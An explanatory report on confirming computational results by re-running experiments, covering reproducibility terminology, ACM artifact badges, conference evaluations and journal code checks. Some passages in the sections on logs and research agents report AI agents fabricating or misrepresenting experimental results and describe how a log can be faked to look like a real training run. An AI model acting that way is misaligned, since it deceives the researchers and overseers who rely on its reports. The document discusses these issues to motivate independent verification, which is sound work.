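# Re-running computational experiments to confirm reported results

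## What it means to re-run an experiment to confirm a logged result

A computational experiment is a study that gets its results from a computer program, such as a climate simulation, a statistical analysis of survey data or the training and testing of a machine-learning model. To re-run one, someone other than its author runs the original code on the original data and compares the new numbers with the reported ones. In the early 1990s, the geophysicist Jon Claerbout began a movement for "reproducible research" among people who process recordings of seismic waves. According to the US National Academies' report *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), Claerbout expected researchers to share data and code openly because small mistakes in code can lead to serious errors in reported results.

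### What an experiment leaves behind

In a hypothetical example, a research agent (an AI system that writes code, runs experiments and reports results with little human help) reports that a new method of fine-tuning (training an already trained model further on a narrower task) scores 81.4% on a test set. The baseline, an existing method used for comparison, scores 80.2%. Each score is the average of three training runs that differ only in their random seed. Each run takes 4 GPU-hours, such as four hours on one graphics processor.

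An experiment like this leaves a folder of files. The code includes a script that trains the model and another that tests it. The data are the training examples and the test examples, which are kept out of training. Settings, often in a separate configuration file, fix choices such as how fast the model learns and how many times it goes through the data. A seed is the number that starts a random number generator, so the same seed gives the same random choices, such as the order of the training examples. While the program runs, it writes a log, which is a record of times, errors and intermediate scores. At the end it may save the trained model's weights. The agent then copies the scores from the files into the table in the report. A logged result is a number that appears both in the report and in the files of the run that supposedly produced it. Artifacts are whatever the author releases with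 a paper, such as code, data, weights or instructions.

Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Autonomous Research Agents* that an accuracy of 0.91 is correct only relative to a particular data split, seed, chain of preprocessing steps and metric definition. A paper's methods section rarely has room for all of this. The National Academies therefore recommended that researchers share the input data (or a script that generates them), the computational steps and their parameters (ideally in executable form), and a description of the computing environment, including the operating system, hardware and software libraries. For steps that nobody can repeat exactly, they also recommended sharing the intermediate results and outputs.

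### Why a log cannot confirm itself

In the constructed example, the agent wrote the training script, ran it, kept the log and wrote the report. If the log and the report both give 81.4%, the match shows only that the agent copied the number correctly, not that the training took place as described. A few lines of code can print a convincing log without training anything. Comparing the log with the report also misses honest mistakes. The log may come from an earlier version of the code, or the test script may have read the wrong file. In *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioral sciences*, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) list coding mistakes, transcription errors and faulty record keeping among the causes of results that fail to reproduce, and regard many of them as unintentional.

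A reader cannot tell from a table of results whether the experiment was actually run. Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, print two plausible tables of scores for models that classify the sentiment of a text and ask the reader which came from a real training run, though neither did. A paragraph on optimizers, batch sizes and hardware is just as easy to invent. Logs from commercial services such as Weights & Biases do not prove that a result is real either, because the author decides what to log and which runs to share, and can alter the logs before sharing them. Even working code shows only what it can produce, and the reported number may come from a different, more favorable run.

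A hash chain makes a log hard to alter by storing with each entry a short fingerprint of the entries before it, so that a later edit breaks the chain. However, it protects only what someone entered. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites a preprint that tested this with 28 deliberate omissions and fabrications. A hash chain over the log that the agent's own software kept about itself flagged none of them, while a log kept outside that software flagged all 28. This is a single preprint, but its logic is hard to dispute, since an event that never entered the log cannot break the chain.

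Keita and Homan would go further and have conferences require a signed record of each experiment, made by independent software as the experiment runs and signed with a key the author does not have. They have built such a system, K-Veritas. It also counts runs that failed or that the author discarded, but it misses runs it did not monitor. Such a record ties the reported number to a run that happened, but it does not show that the code would give the same number when someone else runs it. A score that depends on an undeclared file on the author's machine could have a valid signature even if nobody else could reproduce it. Re-running the experiment cannot prove that the original run took place, but it provides a second source for the number that does not depend on the author's records.

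### Re-execution, reimplementation, robustness checks and replication

People who say they have "checked" a result may mean different things. Dreber and Johannesson (2025), in *A framework for evaluating reproducibility and replicability in economics*, distinguish five types of study, three that use the original data and two that use new data. Four terms are enough for most purposes.

Re-execution, or re-running, keeps the original code and the original data. The checker, who may be a person or an AI agent, runs the example's scripts and sees whether 81.4% and 80.2% come out. A match establishes that the released files produce the reported numbers, and that the numbers do not depend on something peculiar to the author's machine. It does not establish that the code is right, because, as the National Academies note, a second researcher who runs faulty code will get results that are consistent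 but still incorrect. If the agent's test script counts some wrong answers as correct, it will count them as correct again. Re-running also brings a second reader to the code, which sometimes leads to unexpected discoveries. The National Academies committee mentions an attempt to reproduce earlier results in economics that exposed errors in a statistics program many researchers in the field relied on.

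Reimplementation keeps the data but starts from the description of the method. In the example, the checker would write a new training script from the agent's account of its fine-tuning method, without looking at the original. Success is stronger evidence than a successful re-run, because two programs written separately are unlikely to contain the same bug. It also shows that the description is complete enough to use. Failure is harder to interpret. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues had AI agents reimplement the analyses of 48 social-science papers that human checkers had already found reproducible. The agents received the data and a description of the methods, but not the original code or results. For the three best agents, the new coefficients had the same sign as the original ones more than 85% of the time and fell within the original 95% confidence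 intervals more than 70% of the time. The team traced most of the discrepancies to papers that had not fully specified their methods, and fewer to mistakes by the agents. A reimplementation may therefore fail because the description is incomplete, even if the reported number is correct.

A robustness check keeps the data and makes reasonable changes to the analysis. In the example, a checker might change the learning rate for both arms, or add seeds, and see whether the new method still performs better. This tests the conclusion more than the number, since nobody expects to get exactly 81.4% under different settings.

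Replication tests the same claim on new data. If the new fine-tuning method also beats the baseline on a test set that the agent never used, its advantage is less likely to be specific to the original dataset. A failed replication does not show that the original number was wrong, because the method may have scored exactly 81.4% on the original test set and have no advantage on other data.

The success rates of these checks vary widely with how much of the original material is available. The best evidence comes from SCORE, a program funded by the US defense research agency DARPA, in which 865 researchers examined claims from social and behavioral science papers published from 2009 to 2018. Miske and colleagues ran its reproducibility tests, counting a result as at least approximately reproduced if it came within 15% of the original figure, or within 0.05 for p-values. When the checkers had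 both code and data (about 83 papers), 88% passed and 75% matched precisely. When they had only the data and had to write new code (about 22 papers), 73% passed and 43% matched precisely. When they also had to rebuild the dataset from its sources (about 40 papers), the rates fell to 38% and 11%. The groups are small, and authors who share their code may be more careful to begin with, so the missing files may not explain the whole difference.

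To test robustness, the SCORE program had at least five independent analysts reanalyze each of 100 papers in their own way. *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), an announcement by the Center for Open Science, the nonprofit that coordinated much of the program, reports that 34% of the reanalyses gave the same result within a narrow tolerance, while 74% led to the same conclusion. Of 164 papers that SCORE teams tried to replicate with new data, 49% held up, and the new effects were on average less than half as large as the originals. The program also found only weak relations between its different measures of repeatability and credibility, so a successful re-run is rather weak evidence that a result would hold up with new data.

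### "Reproduced" and "replicated"

Different fields have given "reproduce" and "replicate" opposite meanings, and some use the two words interchangeably. The National Academies define reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions of analysis, and replicability as getting consistent results across studies that each collect their own data.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer science, introduced badges for papers whose results others had confirmed. Originally, "Results Replicated" meant that the confirmation used the author's own artifacts, and "Results Reproduced" meant that it was completely independent. When *Communications of the ACM*, the society's magazine, presented the badges, it called the check with the author's artifacts "a weak form of reproducibility" and an important first step. In 2020, after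 discussions with the National Information Standards Organization, the ACM swapped the two definitions. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) defines "Results Reproduced" as a different team obtaining the result with the author's artifacts, and "Results Replicated" as a different team obtaining it with artifacts it developed on its own. Badges from before the change in mid-May 2020 are version 1.0, and later ones are version 1.1.

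A "Results Replicated" badge from 2019 therefore certifies something different from one from 2021, so readers need to check the version. Even after the exchange, the ACM's terms do not fully match those of the National Academies, since the ACM's "replicated" requires new artifacts and the committee's "replicability" requires new data. From here on, "re-execution" and "re-running" mean running the original code on the original data, "reimplementation" means writing new code from a description, and "replication" on its own means a study with new data. Where a badge or a cited study uses these words differently, the text gives its meaning.

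### Why research agents make the question urgent

A research agent's report often reaches people who never see the code, logs or intermediate files, and the agent that wrote the report usually produced all of them. Early evidence suggests that the numbers in such reports need checking. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) studied a benchmark in which only 21 of 135 agent-written submissions passed an integrity audit. They found that most of the unsupported numbers in their sample were real values taken from the wrong experiment, metric or run. Checks within a team of agents can help. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes two case studies in which subordinate agents invented or misrepresented results five times, and a supervising agent instructed to double-check their work caught every instance before the final draft. But two case studies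 are limited evidence, and someone outside the team still can't tell what the supervisor missed.

Outsiders could confirm a logged result by re-running the experiment if the developers of "AI scientist" systems released what is needed. These systems automate stages of research, and in some cases everything from idea to manuscript. Ding and colleagues surveyed them and read the papers on 24 runnable systems to see what each one made public. Twenty (83%) released code. Only nine (38%) released seeds or execution traces, and since either was enough to count, the share with both may be lower. The survey defines a trace as a seed together with the record of prompts, tool calls, models and outputs that a checker needs to reconstruct the run; a screenshot or a selected transcript does not qualify. For the other fifteen systems, a checker may be able to run the code again, but cannot repeat the run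 that produced a particular number and has no record of that run to compare with the new one.

Releasing code also does little by itself to guard against an invented number, because a repository can look sound even if no run ever produced the reported score. One person classified the systems, and the survey did not test whether any of the repositories run, so 83% is best read as an upper limit on the share of these systems whose code a checker could use. The corpus includes five systems from neighboring fields such as chemistry and materials science, but excluding them changes little, with 42% of the remaining systems having released seeds or traces.

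Someone re-running an experiment first finds out what a conference or journal has already checked, then decides which results are worth re-running. The checker rebuilds the experiment in a clean environment, meaning a fresh machine or software container that holds only the declared inputs and none of the original outputs. Even with the same seeds, the numbers may differ slightly because GPUs do not always repeat their arithmetic exactly. The checker therefore needs a tolerance, the largest difference that still counts as agreement, and a procedure for tracing the cause of larger differences. AI agents can do some of this work. Whoever does it should also state what a match does not confirm.

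## How conferences check artifacts and what their badges certify

Before spending computing time on a paper, a checker can look for badges on its first page. Many computer science conferences run an artifact evaluation, in which volunteers examine the code and data behind accepted papers and decide which badges each paper earns. The first took place in 2011 at ESEC/FSE, a software engineering conference, according to D'Elia, Doudali and colleagues (2025) in *Lessons Learned from Five Years of Artifact Evaluations at EuroSys*. They ran the evaluations at EuroSys, a large computer systems conference, from 2021 to 2025 and published the timetable and badge counts.

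### From submission to decision

Authors can choose to submit their artifacts for evaluation after EuroSys accepts their papers. Since 2022, they have had between 12 and 18 days from the acceptance notice to do so. They submit the paper, a link to the code and data, a list of the badges they want and an artifact appendix. The appendix describes the hardware, software and settings the experiments need, lists the main claims the artifact supports, and explains how to run each experiment and compare its output with the paper. In the fine-tuning example, the main claim would be that the new method beats the baseline, and the appendix would name the training and test scripts, the type of GPU and the table that contains 81.4% and 80.2%.

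The reviewers are mostly graduate students and early-career researchers who nominate themselves. The chairs aim for three or four reviewers per artifact and give each reviewer one to three artifacts. Reviewers begin with a short "kick the tires" phase, looking for anything that would block a full evaluation, such as a missing script, hardware they do not have or a remote login that fails. USENIX, the association that runs the networked systems conference NSDI, asks NSDI authors for instructions that let a reviewer try the artifact on a toy input within about 30 minutes. At EuroSys, if a problem remains, the chairs can ask the authors for missing material or move the artifact to another reviewer.

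In the main evaluation, each reviewer follows the appendix and runs the experiments. Reviewers may use their own machines, academic clouds such as Chameleon and CloudLab, or, if no other machine will do, the authors' machines remotely. Reviewers know who the authors are but remain anonymous to them, and both sides exchange messages through the submission website. Authors see each review as soon as it is filed and can repair the code or the appendix until the deadline. A badge therefore applies to the repaired package and does not record how many messages it took to get the code running. D'Elia and colleagues also saw authors accidentally delete key scripts or data while tidying an artifact for its final upload, and thorough reviewers caught the deletions.

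The reviewers then agree on whether to award each badge the authors requested. The conference prints the badges on the paper's first page. The authors add the appendix to the paper and deposit the artifact in a repository that gives it a DOI, a permanent identifier.

All of this usually has to happen between paper acceptance and the deadline for the final version. EuroSys allowed more than 40 days from artifact submission to decision in most editions up to spring 2024, but only 18 to 20 days in the next three. At SC, a major supercomputing conference, reviewers have eight hours per artifact, according to SC25's *AD/AE Process & Badges*. Under the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy's *Artifact Evaluation Process* for 2026, experiments should take at most one day to run. The fine-tuning example needs six training runs of 4 GPU-hours each, three per method, so a reviewer with a single GPU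 would need a full day to finish them. In eight hours, the reviewer could train each method only once.

### What a reviewer must have done for each badge

The ACM's current policy defines five badges. One covers availability, two cover artifact quality (Functional and Reusable), and two cover the results (Reproduced and Replicated). The policy does not specify how conferences should review artifacts, so the details below come from the conferences.

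To award the "Artifacts Available" badge, a reviewer confirms that the artifact is in a permanent public archive and that readers can retrieve it, but doesn't need to run it. *Available Badges*, a page on sysartifacts, a website where organisers of systems conferences publish their rules, sets no further requirements for functionality, correctness or documentation. The artifact in the fine-tuning example could earn this badge even if its training script crashed on the first line.

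For "Artifacts Evaluated – Functional", the reviewer checks that the documentation is good enough for someone else to use the artifact, that the package includes the key components the paper describes, and that it contains the scripts and data for the experiments in a form that runs. The authors do not have to make the artifact public. The reviewer may run only a small part of the experiments, because EuroSys and many other conferences ask only for a minimal working example. In the fine-tuning case, a reviewer might train on a hundred examples for a few minutes and see the test script print a score, without having to compare it with 81.4%.

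To award the "Artifacts Evaluated – Reusable" badge, the reviewer must find that the artifact meets all the requirements for Functional and that its documentation and structure are good enough for other people to reuse it for new purposes. The reviewer does not have to confirm any number in the paper. cTuning (2020), a group that publishes guidance for artifact reviewers, suggested asking whether the artifact works on a different platform or with different datasets. It also called the ACM's criteria for this badge "quite vague" and proposed giving it to artifacts built on a portable workflow framework.

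"Results Reproduced" is the badge closest to re-execution. A team other than the authors must have obtained the paper's main results, using at least some of the authors' artifacts. At a conference, that team is usually the reviewers. They run the experiments on the same setup as the authors or a comparable one, and check that the results support the main claims within some tolerance, without having to check every number. SC25's committee evaluates only the artifacts that authors have declared as support for the central results, and when a paper reports response times, it may check only whether one algorithm is significantly faster than another. EuroSys reviewers also usually run only some of the experiments before they award the badge. If reviewers got 81.0% and 80.1% in the fine-tuning example, they could reasonably award it, even if they did not re-run the experiments behind the paper's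 other tables.

Under the current definitions, "Results Replicated" requires an independent reimplementation. Reviewers cannot meet this standard when they start from the authors' package and have only a few weeks. Systems conferences award the Reproduced and Functional badges, but not Replicated or Reusable.

A Reproduced badge does not imply that an artifact is Reusable. In *Measuring Ease of Reuse for Security Research Artifacts with Results-Reproduced Badges*, Liang, Balenson and Mirkovic examined 97 artifacts with Results Reproduced badges from two security and privacy conferences. USC Information Sciences Institute summarizes their conclusion in the title *Even Verified Cybersecurity Research Artifacts Can Be Hard to Reuse*. Reviewers confirm that they could get the results within the evaluation period, often with the authors available to answer questions. Later researchers may want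 to use the code on another machine or for another problem, without that help.

A Reproduced badge also does not always mean that the code is public. The ACM treats its badges as independent, so a paper can have any combination of them. At SC25 the badges were cumulative, and an application for Reproduced included the other two badges the conference offered.

### Five years of badges at EuroSys

From 2021 to 2025, EuroSys awarded 161 Available, 136 Functional and 75 Reproduced badges. *Lessons from Five Years of Artifact Evaluation at EuroSys*, a summary on the website of ACM SIGOPS, the ACM's operating systems research group, describes participation as a steady 58% of accepted papers. This is the average of the yearly shares, which ranged from 47% in 2024 to 73% in 2022.

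These are counts of badges awarded, not pass rates. Authors decide whether to submit an artifact and which badges to request, so a paper without a Reproduced badge may have failed the check or never undergone it. EuroSys accepted 293 papers in those years and received artifacts for 165 of them. It awarded 75 Reproduced badges, which is 26% of the accepted papers and 45% of the submitted artifacts. The yearly acceptance rates imply that about 110 papers applied for the badge, so roughly two-thirds of the applicants received it. Even this rate is a poor guide to the conference as a whole, because authors who expect trouble can choose not to apply.

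According to the text of the EuroSys paper, an average of 47% of the papers in the evaluation applied for the Reproduced badge, but its table shows that 47% is the average share that received it. The difference matters most for 2023, when only 25% of the submitted artifacts earned the badge. The paper attributes the low rate to overly long experiments, limited access to special hardware and poor packaging. None of these problems is evidence that the published numbers were wrong.

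Security conferences have recently awarded Reproduced to a larger share of their artifacts than systems conferences have. For NDSS 2026, a network security conference, secartifacts' *Results* lists 114 evaluated artifacts, of which 112 earned Available, 97 Functional and 70 Reproduced. For the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, it lists 56 Available, 46 Functional and 37 Reproduced. The figures do not include how many authors asked for each badge, so they cannot establish that security research is easier to reproduce than systems research.

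The EuroSys organisers describe six problems that return every year. One is lack of time, since the evaluation must end before authors submit their final papers. The organisers suggest that authors start preparing artifacts once a paper survives the first round of review, though some of these papers will still be rejected, and their authors may need to change the artifact before submitting elsewhere. In the long run, the organisers would separate the evaluation deadline from the final paper deadline, which would need the publishers' cooperation.

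Another problem is that paper reviewers do not talk to artifact reviewers. Authors choose which claims artifact reviewers check, and reviewers have repeatedly asked why authors left out parts of the paper that seemed important. The organisers propose adding a field to the paper review form for the claims and experiments that the artifact should support. The conference would pass this list to the artifact committee and could later publish it with the paper. This would strengthen the Reproduced badge more than giving artifact reviewers extra time, because a careful re-run of a minor experiment still leaves the main claim unchecked.

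Special hardware is an increasingly common obstacle, particularly in machine learning research that needs powerful GPUs. Some results can be reproduced only on the authors' machines, and some institutions do not let outsiders log in. The organisers want each conference to announce which hardware its reviewers have, so that authors can design smaller experiments for it or give reviewers access to their own. Using the authors' machines lets reviewers run the experiments, but it makes the check less independent. If a script depends on an undeclared file on one of those machines, a re-run there will succeed because the file is present.

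The remaining difficulties concern continuity, storage and the badge definitions. New chairs usually run each edition, and much of what their predecessors learned never gets written down. NDSS and USENIX Security appoint chairs for two overlapping years, and the EuroSys organisers also propose a permanent steering committee. For storage, they would require a repository that issues DOIs and stop authors from deleting artifacts without permission. When they tested the stored links in March 2025, nearly all of them worked, but one author had removed an artifact from Zenodo, a research archive that many conferences recommend. The test checked only whether each address responded, and an artifact can remain online after the software it depends on disappears. The organisers cite a study that found widespread concerns of this kind. *Artifact Evaluations as Authors and Reviewers* (Guilloteau, Poquet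 and colleagues, 2024) describes that study as a survey of 296 artifact descriptions from conferences on parallel and distributed systems.

The organisers would eventually require some form of artifact evaluation, with exceptions for work such as industry papers. They would require availability first and functionality later, but they consider reproducibility unrealistic as a general requirement.

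### Experiments too large to re-run

Artifacts are hard to evaluate in supercomputing research because the experiments may need thousands of processors. The SC conference has required an artifact description with every submission since 2019, but evaluation is optional. In 2021, according to sysartifacts, 48 committee members reviewed 300 descriptions and evaluated the artifacts of 69 papers, with three or four artifacts each.

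Chameleon was the default platform for artifact evaluation at SC24, in November 2024. It supported more than 15 authors and many reviewers, according to the *Report on Challenges of Practical Reproducibility for Systems and HPC Computer Science* (2025), which came out of a workshop held alongside the conference. UCSC OSPO's *AutoAppendix* (2024), a project report from the University of California, Santa Cruz, counts 45 submissions that applied for the badge for confirmed results, with one or two for each volunteer to assess. The project re-examined 18 of them, choosing experiments that would be easy to repeat on Chameleon and preferring those that needed only one machine. Its sample therefore leaves out the large computations that make supercomputing artifacts hard to check. The later *AutoAppendix* paper (2025) offers templates for setting up experiments on Chameleon, which should save authors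 and reviewers some work.

SC24 also introduced written evaluation reports, according to SC26's *Reproducibility Initiative*. In these reports, reviewers explain why they awarded some badges and withheld others, and the conference publishes the explanation with the paper. The reports are more useful than the badges for deciding whether to re-run an experiment. For example, a report might show that a badge is missing because the reviewers had no access to suitable hardware.

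At SC25, authors may offer a smaller version of an experiment to show that the artifact works, but reviewers cannot award the Reproduced badge if the main results needed ten times the resources and time. Authors also cannot ask reviewers to pay for commercial cloud computing. The limit on smaller experiments protects the meaning of the badge, but it also makes the results that need the most computing, which few outsiders have the resources to check, the least likely to earn one.

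In its guidance for the 2023 edition of MICRO, a computer architecture conference, cTuning warned that re-running deep-learning training may take weeks or months, so reviewers may not be able to award the Reproduced badge to every artifact. Reviewers could instead download the trained weights and run the test script, which would confirm the weights' score but not that the described training produced them. The lack of a Reproduced badge on a paper that trains a large model is therefore very weak evidence against its results.

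### Conference rules in 2026

The conferences of 2026 differ in which badges they offer and in what happens to a paper that fails.

| Conference | Field | Badges | Can a failed check cost the paper its place? | Time from artifact deadline to decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSDI '26 | Systems | Available | No | 24 days |
| NSDI '26, fall round | Networked systems | Available, Functional, Reproduced | No | 65 days |
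| USENIX Security '26, cycle 2 | Security | Available (mandatory), Functional, Reproduced | Yes, for Available | 19 days for Available, 41 for the others |
| MLSys '26 | Machine learning systems | Available, Functional, Reproduced | No | 39 days |

OSDI now checks artifacts less thoroughly than in 2024, when it assessed whether they worked and whether a paper's key results could be reproduced, according to USENIX's *OSDI '24 Call for Artifacts*. For 2026, USENIX offers only the Available badge, which a paper can earn without any reviewer running its code.

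USENIX Security requires artifacts to be available as a condition of publication. According to the USENIX call, authors must share their artifacts when they submit the paper or justify keeping them private, and at least two committee members review each artifact. If the artifact then fails the availability check, the conference withdraws its acceptance of the paper, according to secartifacts' *Submission instructions*. The Functional and Reproduced checks are optional and take place after the final papers are due, with about four weeks for reviewers and authors to work out problems. This schedule eases the time pressure found at EuroSys and is close to the separate deadlines that the EuroSys organisers want in the long term.

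At MLSys, which covers the hardware and software behind machine learning, artifact evaluation is voluntary and does not affect acceptance. MLSys' *Call for Artifact Evaluations* encourages authors to aim for the Reproduced badge. It invites even first-year PhD students to review and asks reviewers to be available from March 8 to April 8. ACM CAIS, a newer conference on AI systems, also has a voluntary evaluation in 2026, and its *Artifact Evaluation* page requires papers that earn a badge to include an appendix on the artifact. D'Elia and colleagues found that general machine learning conferences have no artifact evaluation and rely on other initiatives, such as the ML Reproducibility Challenge. If the fine-tuning example appeared at one of these conferences, readers could infer nothing about its code from the lack of a badge.

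### Should the ACM define its badges more strictly?

D'Elia and colleagues complain that the ACM defines what its badges mean but doesn't prescribe what reviewers must do. They describe a "hidden curriculum" of criteria that only people who have been through several evaluations are likely to know. Conference rules for 2025 and 2026 support their complaint. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepts scaled-down experiments for the Reproduced badge if the authors explain convincingly why they are significant, while SC25 refused the badge when the original experiment was ten times larger than the scaled-down one. USENIX accepts code on GitHub as permanently available at OSDI but not at its security conference. The ACM defines a reproduced result as one that another team obtains "with stated precision" and over multiple trials, but the conference rules discussed here don't set a number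 of trials.

The argument for loose definitions is that the ACM wrote one policy for many fields. An artifact may be a program, a machine-checked proof, a set of survey answers or a computer chip. Researchers who repeat a survey can't expect identical answers, and a reviewer with remote access to a chip can't inspect it as thoroughly as downloaded code. Requiring reviewers to repeat every experiment in full would exclude research on large systems. Some systems researchers already fear that badges will discourage work that is hard to reproduce.

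This argument justifies different criteria for different fields, but it does not explain why OSDI and USENIX Security, both run by the same association, should disagree about whether GitHub counts as permanent. Nor does it explain why authors should have to guess what reviewers expect. Conferences can solve much of the problem without a new ACM policy by publishing their own criteria. EuroSys gives authors and reviewers checklists that turn each definition into concrete requirements, and in a 2022 survey its committee found that they made evaluation easier. ETAPS, a group of conferences on software theory and practice, also publishes its own criteria, based on the ACM's recommendations.

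Until such criteria are common, a checker who sees a Reproduced badge should look up the conference's rules for that year and read the artifact appendix to see which claims the authors put forward. Where the conference publishes a review report, as SC has since 2024, the report also gives the reviewers' reasons. Without a report, the safest assumption is that reviewers ran only the experiments behind the claims in the appendix, possibly on a smaller scale than in the paper.

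## How journals check computations before publication

Journals have no meeting date to keep to, so their editors can delay publication until someone else has run a paper's code and obtained the same numbers. Several journals in economics and political science now do this. Most conferences evaluate artifacts after they have accepted a paper, so authors whose code fails usually lose only a badge.

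Few journals check data or code before publication. *Journal Research Data Policies in Materials Science* (2026) found that 36.3% of materials science journals require authors to make their data available by publication, but only three have a data or code referee, who checks that the data are complete and that the code basically works. *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (2026) reviews journals that publish machine learning research and identifies only one, IEEE Access, with a procedure for verifying code after publication.

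### A data editor re-runs the code

The American Economic Association (AEA), whose journals include the *American Economic Review*, appointed Lars Vilhuber of Cornell University as its first data editor in 2018. A data editor is responsible for the data and code behind a journal's papers. Vilhuber's lab began checking papers in September 2019 and now handles about 400 a year, according to the AEA Data Editor's *Impacts of AEA data editing*. Undergraduates run almost all the checks after about 20 hours of training. They report on each paper's replication package (the economists' term for the data, code and instructions), and the authors correct the package before publication.

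The check comes before final acceptance, and publication depends on it. The American Economic Association's *Data and Code Availability Policy* (February 2026 version) requires each package to include a README file that lists the software versions, links every program to the tables and figures it produces, and estimates the running time, part by part if the parts differ a lot. The policy sets no maximum running time, so the README for the fine-tuning example could give an estimate of 24 GPU-hours.

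Economists often work with tax records or commercial data that they are not allowed to share. They must still publish the code, keep the data for at least five years and explain how another researcher can get access, including the cost and the time it takes. An offer to share data "upon request" is generally not enough if the authors decide which requests to grant. Authors also tell the data editor whether they can lend a private copy of the data to the lab or to a third party who runs the code for the lab.

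Sometimes the lab can run only part of a package. One example is the package for an award-winning 2021 paper by Manasi Deshpande, Tal Gross and Yalun Su on disability benefits and financial distress. The AEA Data Editor's *AEJ Best Papers 2024 and replication packages* (2024) records that the lab ran the package "partially" and that the package needs ZTRAX, a collection of property records that researchers can no longer obtain.

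The approved package becomes the version of record that readers receive, and the article's acknowledgments mention any requirement that the editors had to change. The depth of the check also varies by journal. Short conference papers in *AEA Papers and Proceedings* must meet the same policy but get a more limited check, according to the AEA Data Editor's *Preparing Replication Packages for 2026 AEA Papers and Proceedings* (2026).

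### A political science journal that contracts the work out

The *American Journal of Political Science* (AJPS) has required authors to post their data since 2012 and has verified their results since 2015. It hired a third party, the Odum Institute at the University of North Carolina, to verify quantitative papers. The Cornell Center for Social Sciences now does this work.

Verification begins when the author of an accepted manuscript submits the final draft. Staff run the analyses, compare the output with the article and send any problems back to the author, repeating the process until the numbers agree. The American Journal of Political Science's *AJPS Verification Policy* requires successful verification before publication. Authors with restricted data can ask the editor for an exemption, but they must still supply the code, and the article opens with a note about the restriction. In 2017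 the journal also encouraged exempt authors to lend their data to the verifiers, so that someone outside the team would have run the analysis even if readers could not.

For long simulations, the American Journal of Political Science's *Guidelines for Preparing Verification Files* (2023) let authors omit the intermediate datasets if they provide the simulation results, the full code and a seed. A checker can then rebuild the final tables in minutes. That alone would not test the simulation itself, which is presumably why the guidelines also require the full code.

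The American Journal of Political Science reports the outcome in a standard sentence after the abstract, using wording from its *Guidelines for Accepted Articles*. In that sentence, the journal names the Cornell center and states that the deposited data and code replicate "the numerical results reported in the main text". In this report's terms, that is a successful re-execution. Authors must also deposit code for the online supplement, but the sentence does not cover the numbers in the supplement.

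Other political science journals have similar arrangements. Political Analysis (2025) has its own replication team, which re-runs the computations in conditionally accepted papers before the editor formally accepts them. SPPQ, a journal on politics in the US states, sends accepted papers to the Odum Institute for checking.

### Editors who advise the authors

The *Journal of the American Statistical Association* (JASA) began reviewing papers for reproducibility in 2016, in the section that publishes applied work. In the first half of that year, fewer than 20% of the section's papers came with any code or data, according to JASA. Since September 2021, every original research paper in the journal has gone through the review.

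JASA's reproducibility review begins after the first round of peer review, once the editors have invited a revision. Authors then have to submit their code, data and workflow, along with a form that describes the files and explains how to reproduce the findings. An associate editor for reproducibility usually does the review. According to *JASA Partners with Authors to Enhance Reproducibility* (Wrobel, Hector and colleagues, 2024), this editor typically reads the form and the README, looks through the folders, and reads the code to see whether a newcomer could follow it. The editor may then run some examples or a few key pieces of code before sending the authors a list of improvements. If an ordinary peer reviewer does the review instead, trying to run the code is welcome but not required, according to JASA's *Reviewer Guidelines*.

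Wrobel and colleagues call themselves "partners in" reproducibility rather than "officers of" it who check every number. They care most about whether readers can use and build on a new method. They also note that many JASA papers involve large datasets or heavy computation. If the journal insisted on matching numbers, it would either discourage such papers or hold less computationally demanding ones to a higher standard.

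This is a good argument against requiring a full re-run, but a weaker one against running the parts that take little time or compute. The AEA's lab runs what it can and records when a check was partial, and the same could work for an analysis that takes ten minutes. In the fine-tuning example, a JASA editor might confirm that the seeds and scripts are there, try the test script on one saved model, and approve the package without reproducing the 81.4% figure.

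JASA doesn't reject papers because of their code, but it returns an accepted paper for further revision if its authors ignore the editors' requests. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) notes that the form also asks about restrictions on access to the data or on running the code. Readers can find the code on GitHub, and since 2023 an annual award has recognized outstanding packages, including ones too demanding to run on a laptop. Publication in JASA therefore means that someone found the package complete and understandable, not that anyone reproduced the paper's numbers.

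### A codechecker who issues a public certificate

*CODECHECK* (Nüst and Eglen, 2021) describes a volunteer initiative of the same name that any journal, conference or author can use. The author supplies code, data and instructions, and a codechecker who is not one of the paper's peer reviewers runs the code. When something breaks, the codechecker reports it and waits for the author to fix it. The job takes two to five hours, not counting computing time. The codechecker then writes a certificate that describes how the code ran and includes the regenerated figures and tables. They deposit the certificate and code in a public archive, along with the data unless the data are sensitive or too large.

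Each journal decides when to check a paper's computations and how much the result affects the editor's decision. If the check comes before peer review, the editor can use the result to decide whether to send the paper to reviewers. A check after acceptance only adds credit. Nüst and Eglen like checks after publication least because they have the smallest effect on how journals work. About half of their first 25 certificates covered preprints, classic papers or articles already in print, so no editor's decision depended on those checks.

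In one of these checks, in June 2020, Stephen Eglen re-ran the code for an Imperial College London report on the spread of COVID-19 in the United States. The run took about 17 hours. Eglen wrote in *CODECHECK certificate 2020-012* that the key findings were reproducible and the results "qualitatively similar", with some differences in absolute values. The paper later changed during peer review, so it needed another check. Eglen also reproduced the key finding of the Imperial group's better-known Report 9, on measures to slow the pandemic. The University of Cambridge pointed out that Eglen had not reviewed that report's epidemiology.

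In *CODECHECK*, a talk given in April 2026, Eglen and Nüst (2026) explained that a check confirms that the code generates the expected number of output files. Checkers publish these files but don't have to compare their contents. Code Ocean, a cloud service, tries to keep a paper's code runnable for everyone indefinitely, whereas CODECHECK requires only that the code ran once for someone else. Nüst and Eglen thought that a completed check would justify the ACM's Functional badge but not its Reproduced badge. Many codecheckers do compare figures, so it is worth reading the certificate to see what the checker looked at.

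For computations that take days, Nüst and Eglen suggest a small example that shows the workflow running, and two of the first 25 checks used only part of the data. For sensitive data, they suggest synthetic or redacted versions, or secure facilities that release results without the raw data. Sensitive data remFree a weak point in practice, and the 2026 talk lists freely available code and data as a condition. A data editor who can borrow a private copy of the data can more easily check papers that use confidential records.

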